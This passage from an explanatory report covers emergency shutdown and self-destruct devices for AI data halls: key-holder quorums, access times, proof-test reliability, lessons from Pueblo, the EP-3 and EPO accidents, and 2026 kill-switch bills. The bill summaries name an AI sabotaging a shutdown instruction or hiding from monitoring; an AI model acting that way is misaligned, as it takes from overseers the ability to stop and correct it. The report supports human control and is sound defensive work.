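1. On 11 February, staff and contractors were replacing the locks on two safes. They replaced one without trouble. On the other, the lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt didn't move.
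2. The ceremony should have started at 21:00 UTC on 12 February, according to *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020).
3. On 14 February, a locksmith started drilling. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the key-holders, recalls that the job was supposed to take a few hours but took two days.
4. The ceremony started at 01:00 UTC on 16 February, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) records. That was 76 hours late.

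Davies (2020) reports in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the drilling took about 20 hours. The safe's unusual materials complicated the work, and the drilling set off anti-burglary mechanisms in the lock. Before drilling, the staff had to consider whether someone had entered the combination wrongly. They couldn't keep trying, because such locks impose longer and longer waits after failed attempts. They also had to finish before the key-holders flew home and the quorum was lost.

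The delay did not harm internet users. The ceremony was meant to produce signatures for April to June, so the organisers still had about seven weeks. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) adds that a complete replica facility in Virginia was available.

The safe's design also suited its purpose. Davies explains that the main aim is to prevent undetected access, because IANA can replace the key if it knows that someone has broken in. IANA can therefore accept a safe that is very slow to open when something goes wrong. A destruct device can't be that slow to open, at least on the key-holders' side. A replica in another state wouldn't help either, because the device has to destroy the model in this particular hall.

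A company should therefore avoid keeping every key-holder's token in one safe, or behind a lock that shuts people out after a few mistakes. Spare tokens help if a key-holder loses one, but each spare is also another way to cast a vote. The company could keep each spare in its own sealed container, controlled by a different department, and check the seals every day. If one safe held all the spares, a thief who opened it could get a quorum, and a jammed lock could make them all inaccessible.

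### Facebook's engineers at the door

On 4 October 2021, a routine maintenance command accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. An auditing tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Richard (2022) says in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* that the outage lasted about six hours.

The day after the outage, Facebook (2021) explained that its engineers couldn't reach the data centres in the normal way because the networks were down. Their separate emergency network had failed too, and the outage had disabled the internet address system that many of their internal tools for investigating outages relied on. The company sent engineers to the sites, but strict physical security made the buildings hard to enter, and the equipment was hard to modify even in person. Facebook said activating the secure access procedures took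 extra time, but didn't say how much.

Facebook considered better everyday security worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That tradeoff is reasonable when the delay prolongs an outage, but less reasonable when it gives a thief more time to copy a model.

An emergency may disable the systems people need to reach the emergency controls. Badge readers, telephones and staff directories often depend on the same network, and someone who controls that network might lock the doors deliberately. The key rooms should therefore have mechanical locks, or doors with their own power and access lists, and key-holders should be able to call one another on a separate telephone line.

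Facebook regularly practised losing a whole data centre region, but had never practised losing its global network. A company with a destruct device should practise for that kind of failure by timing how long its key-holders take to reach the device with the badge system and office network switched off.

### Where to put the switches

The actuator should be deep inside the protected area, but the key switches can be in ordinary locked rooms close to where the key-holders work. The votes are counted in the actuator's cabinet, so an attacker who breaks into one key room gets only one vote.

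Suppose two key-holders start 150 metres from their switches. Walking there at 1.5 metres per second takes 100 seconds, and two badge doors add 15 seconds each. If they must also pass through a security vestibule that admits one person every 30 seconds, the first arrives after 160 seconds and the second after 190. In 190 seconds, a thief copying at 10 gigabits per second could take about 240 gigabytes, or 12 per cent of the 2-terabyte model from earlier examples. If the switches are 30 metres away behind one badge door, with no vestibule, both key-holders arrive in 35 seconds and the thief could take about 2 per cent.

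These times don't include deciding whether the alarm is real, and they assume that both people are at work. With a 2-of-3 rule, the device can fire when the second person reaches a switch. If the three key-holders need one, four and twenty minutes to reach their switches, the device can fire after four minutes. A company should therefore plan each shift around the second-fastest time rather than the average.

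The rooms should also be far enough apart that one fire or blocked corridor can't affect them all. A false fire alarm is an easy way to empty every key room at once, and an intruder with access to the building's systems could set one off. One solution is to install a second set of switches at the gatehouse, near where staff gather after an evacuation. Each person's two switches should operate the same relay in the actuator's cabinet, so using both still counts as one vote.

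Davies notes that additional key stations would create more places to attack, and that each would sit unused for longer, giving intruders more opportunity and equipment more time to decay. For a single data centre, one indoor set and one outdoor set of stations seem sufficient, provided guards inspect both every day.

The reversible stop, the network cut-off, should be the easiest control to reach. Its key-holder should be able to operate it from the control room without opening a safe. If that takes ten seconds, a thief copying the model at the same speed gets about 12.5 gigabytes, less than 1 per cent of it. The extra time needed to reach the destructive switches then matters much less.

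The cut-off should normally leave the power on. When Facebook's services went down, power use at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts. The company worried that a sudden rise could damage electrical systems, so it brought services back gradually. Reconnecting a few optical fibres is much simpler, and staff should be able to do it by hand from inside the building, without relying on the network they have just cut.

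## Will it work when needed, and how have earlier destruct systems performed?

A destruct device may sit idle for ten years and then have only one chance to work. People notice when a part fails in equipment they use every day, but if a relay in a destruct trigger rusts solid, the fault stays hidden until a test or an emergency. Continuous monitoring detects a broken cable immediately, but it can't show whether the relay at the end of the cable will still move.

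Engineers look for such faults with proof tests, which are periodic tests of a normally idle device. The time between tests strongly affects the device's reliability.

### The arithmetic of hidden faults

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, gives an approximation for the average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that a device doesn't work when somebody needs it:

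λT/2

Here λ is the rate at which dangerous hidden faults arise, and T is the time between proof tests. When λT is small, it is roughly the chance that a fault arises between two tests. On average, the fault arises halfway through the interval and goes unnoticed for the remaining half.

Suppose an actuator develops two such faults per million hours, or one every 57 years, and staff test it once a year. Then λT is 0.000002 × 8,760 = 0.0175, and the actuator fails on about 0.9 per cent of demands. The risk is close to zero just after a test and about 1.75 per cent just before the next one.

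*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, restricts the formula to devices needed no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as they are tested. A destruct device should easily qualify. However, no operator appears to have published a fault rate for AI destruct hardware, so the figure above is only an illustration.

Now suppose the company adds a second actuator that can erase the same key by itself. The device fails only if both actuators are faulty at once. The chance that both develop a fault in the same interval is (λT)<sup>2</sup>. As Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, show, the second fault then lasts for a third of the interval on average, which gives:

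(λT)<sup>2</sup>/3 ≈ 0.0001

That is 0.01 per cent, almost 90 times lower than for one actuator. But this figure is correct only if the two actuators fail independently. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single problem that disables both. A flood could ruin them, they could come from the same bad batch, or one technician could wire both wrongly.

If 5 per cent of faults affect both actuators, the second actuator gives no protection against those faults, and they contribute 0.05 × 0.88 per cent, or 0.044 per cent. Independent faults add about 0.009 per cent, for a total of about 0.05 per cent. Shared faults account for more than four-fifths of that total.

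| Arrangement | Failure on demand, all faults independent | Failure on demand, 5% of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| One actuator | 0.88% | 0.88% |
| Two, either of which is enough | 0.010% | 0.053% |
| Three, any one of which is enough | 0.0001% | 0.044% |
| Three, of which two must work | 0.031% | 0.072% |

Adding a third identical actuator would therefore barely reduce the failure rate. Making the second actuator different from the first would be better, with parts from another manufacturer and another technician to install it. Reducing the shared faults from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would bring the failure rate of the pair down to about 0.02 per cent.

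Each actuator that can destroy the model by itself adds another way to destroy it by accident. The last arrangement in the table avoids this because a single relay closing by mistake can't complete the circuit, and its failure rate is only slightly higher.

### Testing more often, or more cleverly

Monthly tests would cut the failure rate of a single actuator from 0.9 per cent to 0.07 per cent. But staff have to disarm the device for each test, and they could leave a wire disconnected each time.

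The company can get part of the benefit without extra tests by testing the two actuators at different times. If staff test one in January and the other in July, a fault that affects both can stay hidden for at most six months, as long as staff who find a fault in one immediately check the other. The failure rate of the pair falls from about 0.053 per cent to 0.028 per cent. The 61508 Association's *Staggered Proof Testing Coefficients* (2023) provides formulas for simultaneous and staggered testing, and for tests that miss some faults.

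Missed faults are a serious problem for a destruct device because nobody can test it completely without destroying something. Suppose the yearly test can detect only 80 per cent of the dangerous faults in one actuator, and the rest accumulate from the day of installation. Averaged over ten years, the detectable faults add 0.7 percentage points to the actuator's chance of failing when needed, and the undetectable ones add about 1.75. The total of roughly 2.5 per cent is nearly as high as the 2.8 per cent chance, in the earlier example, that a 2-of-3 group of key-holders fails to act.

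Testing more often would barely help, because even daily tests would not reduce the 1.75 per cent. The company would have to find a test that detects the faults the current one misses, or replace the actuator every few years even if it seems to be working.

### How to test it without firing it

Staff usually test the device in overlapping pieces. To test the electrical path, they replace the actuator with a dummy load, such as a resistor that draws the same current. The key-holders turn their keys, and a meter shows whether enough current arrives. This tests the switches, timer, cables and relays, but not the actuator. It also creates a risk, because if staff leave the dummy load in place, the device will pass every electrical check but destroy nothing. A lamp that lights only when the real actuator is connected would expose the mistake.

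Key erasure is much easier to rehearse than physical destruction. Staff connect the trigger to a duplicate security module that holds a throwaway key for some worthless files. After the key-holders fire the trigger, someone tries to open the files. Staff need a duplicate because the trigger cuts power to the module's memory, which would erase every key in the real one. This tests everything except whether the real module is in working order and whether a spare copy of the real key exists.

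The only direct way to test a device that physically destroys chips is to destroy some. Destroying about 3,000 without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the method works at least 99.9 per cent of the time. At an assumed $30,000 per accelerator, the test would cost $90 million. The company could instead test key erasure by erasing 3,000 throwaway keys from one spare module, which would take about two days at one a minute. Because this would reveal little about how well a module works after eight years in a hot cabinet, some of the test modules should be old ones taken out of service.

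Outside inspectors are useful because the people who built the device probably still hold any mistaken assumptions behind its design. Inspectors can compare the wiring with the drawings and search the company's systems for unrecorded keys and copies of the model.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the keys with a dummy load connected | The trigger delivers enough current | That the actuator works, and that staff reconnected it |
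| Open the breakers during planned maintenance | The racks lose both main and backup power | That the breakers will open next time |
| Erase a throwaway key in a twin module | The method makes files unreadable | The state of the real module, and the absence of spare keys |
| Destroy sample chips | The method kills new chips of that type | That it kills old ones, or thousands at once |
| Bring in outside inspectors | The wiring and records match reality that day | Faults inside sealed parts, and later changes |

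None of these tests covers a full firing in a real emergency, with all the equipment running and people under pressure. The best evidence on that comes from other fields.

### Rockets that have to come apart

Most large American rockets carry a flight termination system to protect people on the ground if the rocket veers off course. In the traditional design, a safety officer on the ground sends two radio commands. The first arms the system and, on many rockets, also shuts down the engines. The second sets off charges that cut open the propellant tanks. Most such rockets carry two receivers with separate batteries, and either receiver can set off the charges.

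Separate arm and destruct commands protect against a stray signal or a slip of the hand, but not against a corrupt officer who can send both. A data centre could likewise require key-holders to arm the device before they fire it, but it would still need a quorum for each step.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a flight termination system to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at a 95 per cent confidence level. Proving this by testing would mean destroying about 3,000 rockets, so engineers calculate it with a statistical model of the system. They also have to search for single failure points and for sneak circuits, which are unintended paths that let current flow where it shouldn't or stop it flowing where it should.

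The ground equipment has to meet the same figure separately. As of February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations counts activation switches, software, auxiliary stations, transmitters and antennas as part of that equipment, along with air conditioning if reliable operation depends on it. If the ground and airborne halves each work 999 times in 1,000, and fail independently, the combination works about 998 times in 1,000. The designer of an AI destruct device should also include everything the device depends on, because a relay that fails once in 10,000 demands is of little use if the room that houses it floods every few years.

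The required reliability now depends on the danger. Guidance in the Federal Register (2025) calls for a "highly reliable" flight safety system if a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties, and allows a less reliable type if the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01. An AI company could similarly require higher reliability from the device that guards its most capable model. But nobody can estimate the harm from an escaped model the way engineers can estimate where a rocket's debris will fall and how many people live there.

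Rocket destruct systems are also tested shortly before they might be needed. The reliability requirement for the ground equipment starts when the preflight tests end, so a hidden fault has little time to develop before the launch. With the fault rate used above and a test three hours earlier, λT/2 would be about 0.0003 per cent. A data centre can't know when an emergency will happen, so even a system that meets the rocket standard could have developed a hidden fault since its last proof test.

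### Starship's extra minute

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket for the first time with its Super Heavy booster. Its flight termination system was autonomous, meaning that onboard computers could issue the destruct command without waiting for an officer. The vehicle strayed from its expected path and the system issued the command, but the rocket broke up only after "an unexpected delay", according to a letter to SpaceX from the FAA (2023), which licenses American launches. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said the delay was nearly a minute, according to Fortune (2023).

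The sensors and computers had reached the right decision and passed it on, but the effect on the rocket was slow, and a test with a dummy load leaves that effect out. The letter gives no cause for the delay, but it lists more analysis and testing of the safety system among 63 corrective actions, most of which concern other problems, such as leaks, fires and the launch pad. The licence covered one launch, so SpaceX had to apply for a modification and show that it had made the corrections. SpaceNews reports that the company said it had improved the system's reliability.

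How much a similar delay would harm an AI company depends on what the company has already switched off. An intruder copying at 10 gigabits per second could take 75 gigabytes in a minute, or just under 4 per cent of the 2-terabyte model used in earlier examples, but could take nothing if the network were already down.

The actuator has to match its target. A destruct circuit that ruins one generation of accelerators may only damage the next, which could have a different package or a larger die. The company should therefore test the circuit by destroying a few samples whenever it changes its hardware, even if the trigger stays the same.

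Outside oversight is harder to copy. SpaceX couldn't fly again until the regulator was satisfied, but no regulator licenses AI destruct devices, so an AI company would have to decide for itself whether to keep its model switched off after a failed test.

### The capture of USS Pueblo

North Korea seized USS Pueblo, an American intelligence ship, on 23 January 1968. The crew tried to destroy the secret documents and equipment aboard before the boarding party arrived. They spent between 20 and 40 minutes on this, according to NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, which was based on interviews with the crew after their release.

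An order to prepare for destruction came fairly early, but the work didn't start until the North Koreans opened fire. The crew burned papers in two or three rubbish bins in a passageway. They packed others into weighted bags to throw overboard, then used laundry bags and mattress covers when those ran out, but only one bag went into the sea.

Even more of the equipment survived. Up to eleven men crowded into a small space with a few fire axes and sledgehammers. They smashed the machines' front panels, which left most of the internal parts intact and jammed the machines in their racks. By the time the men realised this, they couldn't pull the machines out to destroy the parts inside.

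NSA estimated that North Korea captured 50 to 80 per cent of the documents, and that the crew had destroyed only about 5 per cent of the equipment beyond repair. Crypto Museum reports that the crew properly destroyed one of two KW-7 cipher machines by removing its circuit boards and chipping the components to pieces.

The review blamed poor planning, unsuitable tools and a lack of training. Station HYPO's *The Cost of Capture* (2025) adds that investigators faulted Lieutenant Stephen Harris, who led the intelligence detachment, for not drilling his men. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a Navy court of inquiry recommended courts martial for Harris and the ship's captain, partly for failing to train the crew in emergency destruction. The Secretary of the Navy dropped the charges.

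The ship was also carrying far more than it needed, including four cipher machines it had no keys for and old keys from November and December 1967 that the crew should already have destroyed. The post office had been unable to deliver the list authorising their destruction and had returned it. Navy rules required the crew to destroy old keys by the middle of the following month even without the list, but they had not done so.

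### The aircraft on Hainan Island

Thirty-three years later, a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea and landed on Hainan Island. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) made public the US Navy and NSA's joint review of the incident, *EP-3 Damage Assessment*.

The crew of 24 landed 29 minutes after the collision and left the aircraft about 26 minutes after that. They threw most of the cipher keys out of a hatch, along with two laptops and some papers. But two other computers, which held the most sensitive software aboard, survived with their data, as did many documents.

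The crew had only a blunt fire axe, about 16 inches long, for destroying equipment. Someone battered equipment with the metal box that held the cipher keys. The box sprang open and scattered the keys, and the crew lost time gathering them up. Cutting the power locked a tape of intercepted messages inside its recorder. This is another reason for a destruct device to erase its key before it cuts the power.

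Communication also failed. Many of the crew couldn't make out announcements over the noise of the damaged aircraft, and their helmets made it harder. The officer in charge of one group thought they were going to land in the sea, so the group packed its documents into a cabinet to sink with the aircraft. Several people thought this was wrong, but none pressed the point. The officer who should have coordinated the destruction was swinging the axe himself. After landing, the commander assumed the work was complete and didn't order a search.

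The Navy and NSA concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive, and that poor training was the main cause of the loss. One crew member had practised emergency destruction in flight, fifteen had some instruction without drills, and eight had none. A separate Navy report found no fault with the crew, according to CBS News, but recommended regular drills.

| | USS Pueblo, 1968 | EP-3, 2001 |
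|---|---|---|
| Time available | At least 20 to 40 minutes | About 55 minutes, including 26 on the ground |
| Tools | A few axes and sledgehammers, bins, weighted bags | One fire axe and an open hatch |
| Destroyed or thrown out | About 5% of the equipment, some papers | Most cipher keys, two laptops, some papers |
| Captured | 50 to 80% of the documents, nearly all the equipment | Two key computers, many documents, some torn-up keys |
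| Main causes in the reviews | Late start, no training, poor tools, too much aboard | Little training, poor communication, no proper tools |

Both crews had more time than the key-holders of an AI company might have, and neither finished. Turning two keys is much easier than smashing rack-mounted machines, so the crews' failure rates don't carry over to a wired trigger. But they do apply if the lamp that confirms erasure stays dark and somebody has to go into the hall and destroy drives by hand. Without a suitable machine, a marked list of drives and some practice, that person will probably do no better than the crews did.

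### Stamping on laptops

After the aircraft's crew came home, investigators repeated the crew's destruction attempts on similar computers at the Aberdeen Test Center. Testers threw one computer to the floor from about five feet, once and then four more times, with fresh disks at each stage to see which blows did the damage. Someone weighing between 180 and 200 pounds also stamped on laptops until they broke apart.

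None of the three types of computer suffered enough damage to rule out recovering the data. This helped explain why the disks in the two sensitive computers had come back from China shattered, even though one of the laptops had no visible external damage. The investigators believed that Chinese technicians had copied the disks and then destroyed them.

This was a sample-destruction test of the kind described above, but it took place after the emergency. If the Navy had spent an afternoon testing its method on a few old computers beforehand, it would have learned that the method didn't work.

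### What the cipher keys saved

In both incidents, the United States lost cipher machines but little security. After the Pueblo was captured, NSA said it already assumed that an enemy would occasionally capture such equipment, so secrecy had to depend on keys that changed every day. It replaced the future keys that had been aboard the ship. After the aircraft landed in China, the United States replaced all but one of the keys within 15 hours and the last within 11 days.

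The intelligence equipment had no such protection. Its designers had assumed that crews would destroy it in time. The joint review recommended borrowing the approach used for ciphers, including encryption that would make the data on a captured laptop useless.

This is strong practical support for keeping a model's weights encrypted from the start. But replacing a communications key only protects messages sent afterwards, and replacing a model's key doesn't help if a thief already has the encrypted weights and the old key. Pueblo's leftover keys posed the same problem, since anyone who had recorded American messages in November and December could now read them. An AI company therefore has to erase the key before anyone captures it.

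The reassurance about Pueblo's machines also depended on the current keys staying secret. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling keys to the Soviet Union around the time of the capture and continued for years.

Poor records made the damage harder to assess in both cases. Pueblo's crew couldn't say which keys they had destroyed, so NSA had to assume that all of them might have been captured. The United States discovered some of the secret material on the aircraft only when it got the wreckage back. A company that can't list every copy of its model will have the same trouble assessing the damage after its self-destruct device fires, even if the device works perfectly.

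### Big red buttons

Many data centres already have an emergency power-off button that cuts both the mains and the backup power. One person can press it, and unlike a destruct device, it goes off by mistake quite often.

On the evening of 29 August 2021, an electrical dip lasting milliseconds disturbed equipment at the New York subway's control centre. About 40 minutes later, part of the centre lost power. Engineers hired by the state concluded that the most likely cause was someone pressing the emergency button on a power distribution unit, and found that the button had no protective cover. Donelan (2021) reproduces their findings in *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*. Newsday reports that the outage stranded more than 600 passengers on 80 trains, and Bloomberg's *NYC Subway Failed Because Someone Pushed the Wrong Button* puts the shutdown at five hours. Mass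 Transit's *MTA’s Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* reports that poorly organised maintenance delayed the recovery.

On 15 April 2007, a glass cover failed to stop Lonnie Denison, a disgruntled system administrator, from pressing the emergency button at a data centre that controlled California's electricity grid. He broke the glass (Miller 2007, *Guilty Plea in EPO Incident at Power Facility*). The data centre was down for about two hours, and 20 technicians took about seven hours to restore everything. Control Global's *From Brian Mast...a clear non-cyber power attack on Cal-ISO* puts the cost at only $14,000. Officials said that if he had done this in business hours instead of on a Sunday night, it could have disrupted power across the western United States.

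There is no good count of accidental presses. *Tips on Avoiding Emergency Power Off Disconnects in a Data Center* (2012) cites a survey of 453 people responsible for American data centres, 95 per cent of whom had had an unplanned outage in the previous two years. Of those, 51 per cent blamed at least one outage on an accidental power-off or human error. The survey is old, the account is second-hand, and the category covers every kind of human error. But if even a tenth of that 51 per cent had experienced an accidental press, the average data centre would have one about every 40 years, which is tolerable if it only cuts the power but far too often if it permanently destroys a model.

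Accidental presses may be partly due to where the buttons are. UCSD CSE's *Emergency Power Off* describes a covered button at every exit door of a server room at the University of California, San Diego. That placement makes sense for people escaping a fire, but it also puts a button within reach of everyone who leaves the room. TechTarget's *emergency power off (EPO) button* describes accidental presses as historically a major cause of data centre outages. It recommends clear labels and a lift-up cover, preferably with a built-in alarm.

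Guards can themselves cause faults. In *Famous operational issues* (2021), a discussion among network operators, Tony Finch recalls that his workplace fitted a cover over a button after several accidents. He and his colleagues then learned that one kind of cover prevents accidental presses, while the other kind holds the button down once somebody has pressed it.

The labels, covers and alarms all suit a destruct device, but they matter more on the hall's ordinary emergency stop, which somebody will eventually press by accident. The destruct device needs them less because one mistaken or angry person can't fire it alone.

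## When is destruction justified, and who may order it?

If key-holders destroy a data hall by mistake, the company loses the hall, rather than the few hours of service it would lose if they disconnected it by mistake. Destruction is therefore worth ordering only when it would achieve something that disconnection would not.

Destruction helps only where disconnection would fail and destruction would still work, which rules out most emergencies. If unplugging the hall would end the danger, destroying it only adds expense. If another copy of the model is already running elsewhere, neither will stop that copy. Destruction could help if intruders held the building and reconnected everything the staff unplugged, or if a thief already had the encrypted weights and was about to get the key. It could also help if a breaker had stuck closed, so that the racks kept running when the key-holders tried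 to cut the power.

### Putting numbers on it

Four quantities matter:

- p is the probability that the danger is real.
- q is the probability that, if it is real, a reversible stop fails but destruction works.
- H is the harm that destruction would then avert.
- C is the added cost of destroying the hardware instead of just stopping it.

Destruction is justified if:

p × q × H > C

Suppose an alarm sounds at a cluster worth $10 billion. The key-holders think the danger is as likely to be real as not, so p is 0.5, and the company has estimated q at 0.02. Their product is 0.01, so the harm averted must exceed $10 billion / 0.01, or $1 trillion, to justify destruction. That is equivalent to 100,000 deaths at $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators assume.

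The result depends heavily on q, which nobody can measure. If q is 0.002, the harm must exceed $10 trillion to justify destruction. Tired people can't settle a number like that in the minutes after an alarm, so the company should agree on rough values beforehand and give the key-holders a short written rule based on them.

### Disconnect first, then do the sum again

Trying the cut-off first changes both probabilities, because the key-holders find out whether it worked. Suppose that in real emergencies the cut-off visibly fails 3 times in 100 and fails unnoticed 1 time in 100, and that destruction would work in half of those cases. q is then 0.02, as before. Suppose also that ordinary faults make the cut-off visibly fail in 1 false alarm in 100.

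If the key-holders see the reversible cut-off fail, p, the probability that the danger is real, rises to 0.75, and q becomes just the chance that destruction works, which is 0.5. To justify destruction, the harm averted must then exceed $10 billion / (0.75 × 0.5), or about $27 billion.

| What the key-holders know | p | q | Harm needed to justify destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm has sounded | 0.5 | 0.02 | $1 trillion |
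| The cut-off has visibly failed | 0.75 | 0.5 | $27 billion |
| The cut-off seems to have worked | 0.5 | 0.005 | $4 trillion |

Disconnecting first also costs much less on average. Destroying the cluster at every alarm costs $10 billion per alarm. On these assumptions, the cut-off visibly fails at 1 alarm in 50, so destroying the cluster only after a visible failure costs an average of $200 million per alarm.

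The main exception is when the attempt takes time the key-holders need for the destructive step. If intruders are already on the stairs, waiting might halve the chance that destruction works, which would double the harm needed in the middle row.

All this assumes that the company has a working cut-off. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Those organisations should put a tested shutdown method in place before they consider anything destructive.

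The cost also depends on what the device destroys. Erasing a local key that has a spare in another city might lose a day's work, worth perhaps $20 million. With the probabilities in the first row, the harm averted would have to exceed only $2 billion. In practice q would be different, because erasing a key doesn't stop a copy that is already running.

### Costs beyond the machines

The $10 billion covers only the hardware. If the cluster earns $20 million a day and takes a year to replace, the company also loses $7.3 billion in revenue, and the harm needed in the first row rises to $1.73 trillion. Destruction also harms customers. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that if a model suddenly became unavailable, workflows built on it "could be disrupted overnight". Darren Guccione of Keeper Security added that small companies are more exposed because they are more likely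 to depend on a single model.

A company could reduce this loss by moving customers to an earlier version of the model. But if one wrapping key protects every version, erasing that key destroys the earlier versions too, so each version should have its own key.

An AI company may share a data hall with other tenants, such as a hospital and a payroll firm, that never agreed to have their servers burnt. Erasing the AI company's key would leave those tenants' machines unharmed. Physical destruction would be hard to justify in a shared building unless the AI company's racks were in a separate fire-resistant room with their own power and cooling.

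Physical destruction can also kill people. Burning electronics and batteries give off toxic smoke, and firefighters may enter the building without knowing what is in it. Ten deaths, valued at $10 million each, would add only $100 million to a cost-benefit calculation, or 1 per cent of the value of the cluster. That is a good reason to keep staff safety out of the calculation and make an empty hall a condition of destruction. If the company can't guarantee an empty hall, it should choose a method that is safe with people inside, such as key erasure.

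### Destroying the evidence

If a model misbehaves, investigators might want its working memory, its logs, and its weights, which they could use to test whether it does the same thing again. Cutting the power wipes the working memory, erasing the only decryption key makes the weights unreadable, and a fire also destroys any logs still in the data hall.

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, would require a company that received an emergency order under the bill to "preserve the model weights and telemetry" (the system's operating records) as soon as practicable. The sponsors want investigators to have forensic records so that "we actually learn from failures", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

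A company that obeyed a shutdown order by erasing its only key would therefore violate the bill, and could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. But the duty to preserve evidence starts only with the order. A company that wanted to hide evidence would have a reason to trigger its device before then, though other laws against destroying evidence might still apply.

The company can meet most of this duty through the system's design. A one-way link can continuously copy the logs to a recorder in another building. The spare key described earlier, which is held elsewhere, would let investigators access the weights and examine the model if a quorum of key-holders voted to allow it.

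Somebody could steal or run the preserved copy, so this arrangement falls short of a true self-destruct. The bill has no exception for a model that an operator considers too dangerous to exist anywhere. It probably needs one, perhaps with a court or an outside panel deciding.

### What the bills and laws require

The text of the AI Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is a draft dated 13 July 2026, ten days before he introduced the bill with Representative Nathaniel Moran. The draft would cover an AI system if its training used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

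Within 90 days of enactment, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to make rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts
- shut it down

The Secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and a graduated scheme that starts with milder steps, such as slowing the system down or disabling one of its capabilities. Ordinary violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

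An emergency order would require a "covered incident" outside structured testing. This could be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. It could also be sabotage of a shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring system, or a wider loss of control. The $100 million threshold makes sense for a reversible stop, but preventing $100 million of damage would not justify destroying a $10 billion cluster, even if it were certain to work.

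Under the draft AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether to order a shutdown. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers and no universal switch. The draft doesn't specify how many people inside the company must approve the shutdown.

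The appeal process also assumes that the company can undo the shutdown. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but its request to the Secretary would not suspend the order. A company that won after a month could switch its model back on, but winning would help it very little if it had destroyed the model.

As of 26 November, the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended in early January.

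Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States but let the companies decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected that such an open-ended requirement might cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause delay. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name in the House eight days later.

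A third federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to impose one, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. Their report, which came out on 16 November and which Newsom presented two days later, recommends that developers show they can shut their models down. The state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

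UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that an order would take effect immediately, before any court review. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order after the danger passed. They could therefore hardly order destruction unless every milder measure would fail, which is close to the condition behind q. The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until 7 December.

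Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Systems count as high-risk mainly because of their use, for example in recruitment or border control, so the article doesn't cover a data hall as such.

| Measure | Who could order a stop | Status |
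|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee on 26 November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September; House bill introduced on 24 September |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Introduced in July; sponsors were revising it in November |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Published on 16 November; not binding |
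| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Adopted in 2024 |

None of these measures requires destruction or two people's approval for a stop. Article 14 does contain a two-person rule, but it applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU wanted a second opinion before an action that could seriously harm someone, and the same reasoning applies to destroying a data centre.

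Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises the vague wording of some of these proposals, such as California's "emergency" and the "serious and immediate danger" in the outline of the SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress released on 19 November. Whoever holds the power would have to interpret such phrases under pressure. This is a problem even for a reversible stop, and a destruct device needs a much more specific trigger, such as "the cut-off has operated, and the meter on the outgoing fibre still shows traffic".

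### Nineteen days without two Claude models

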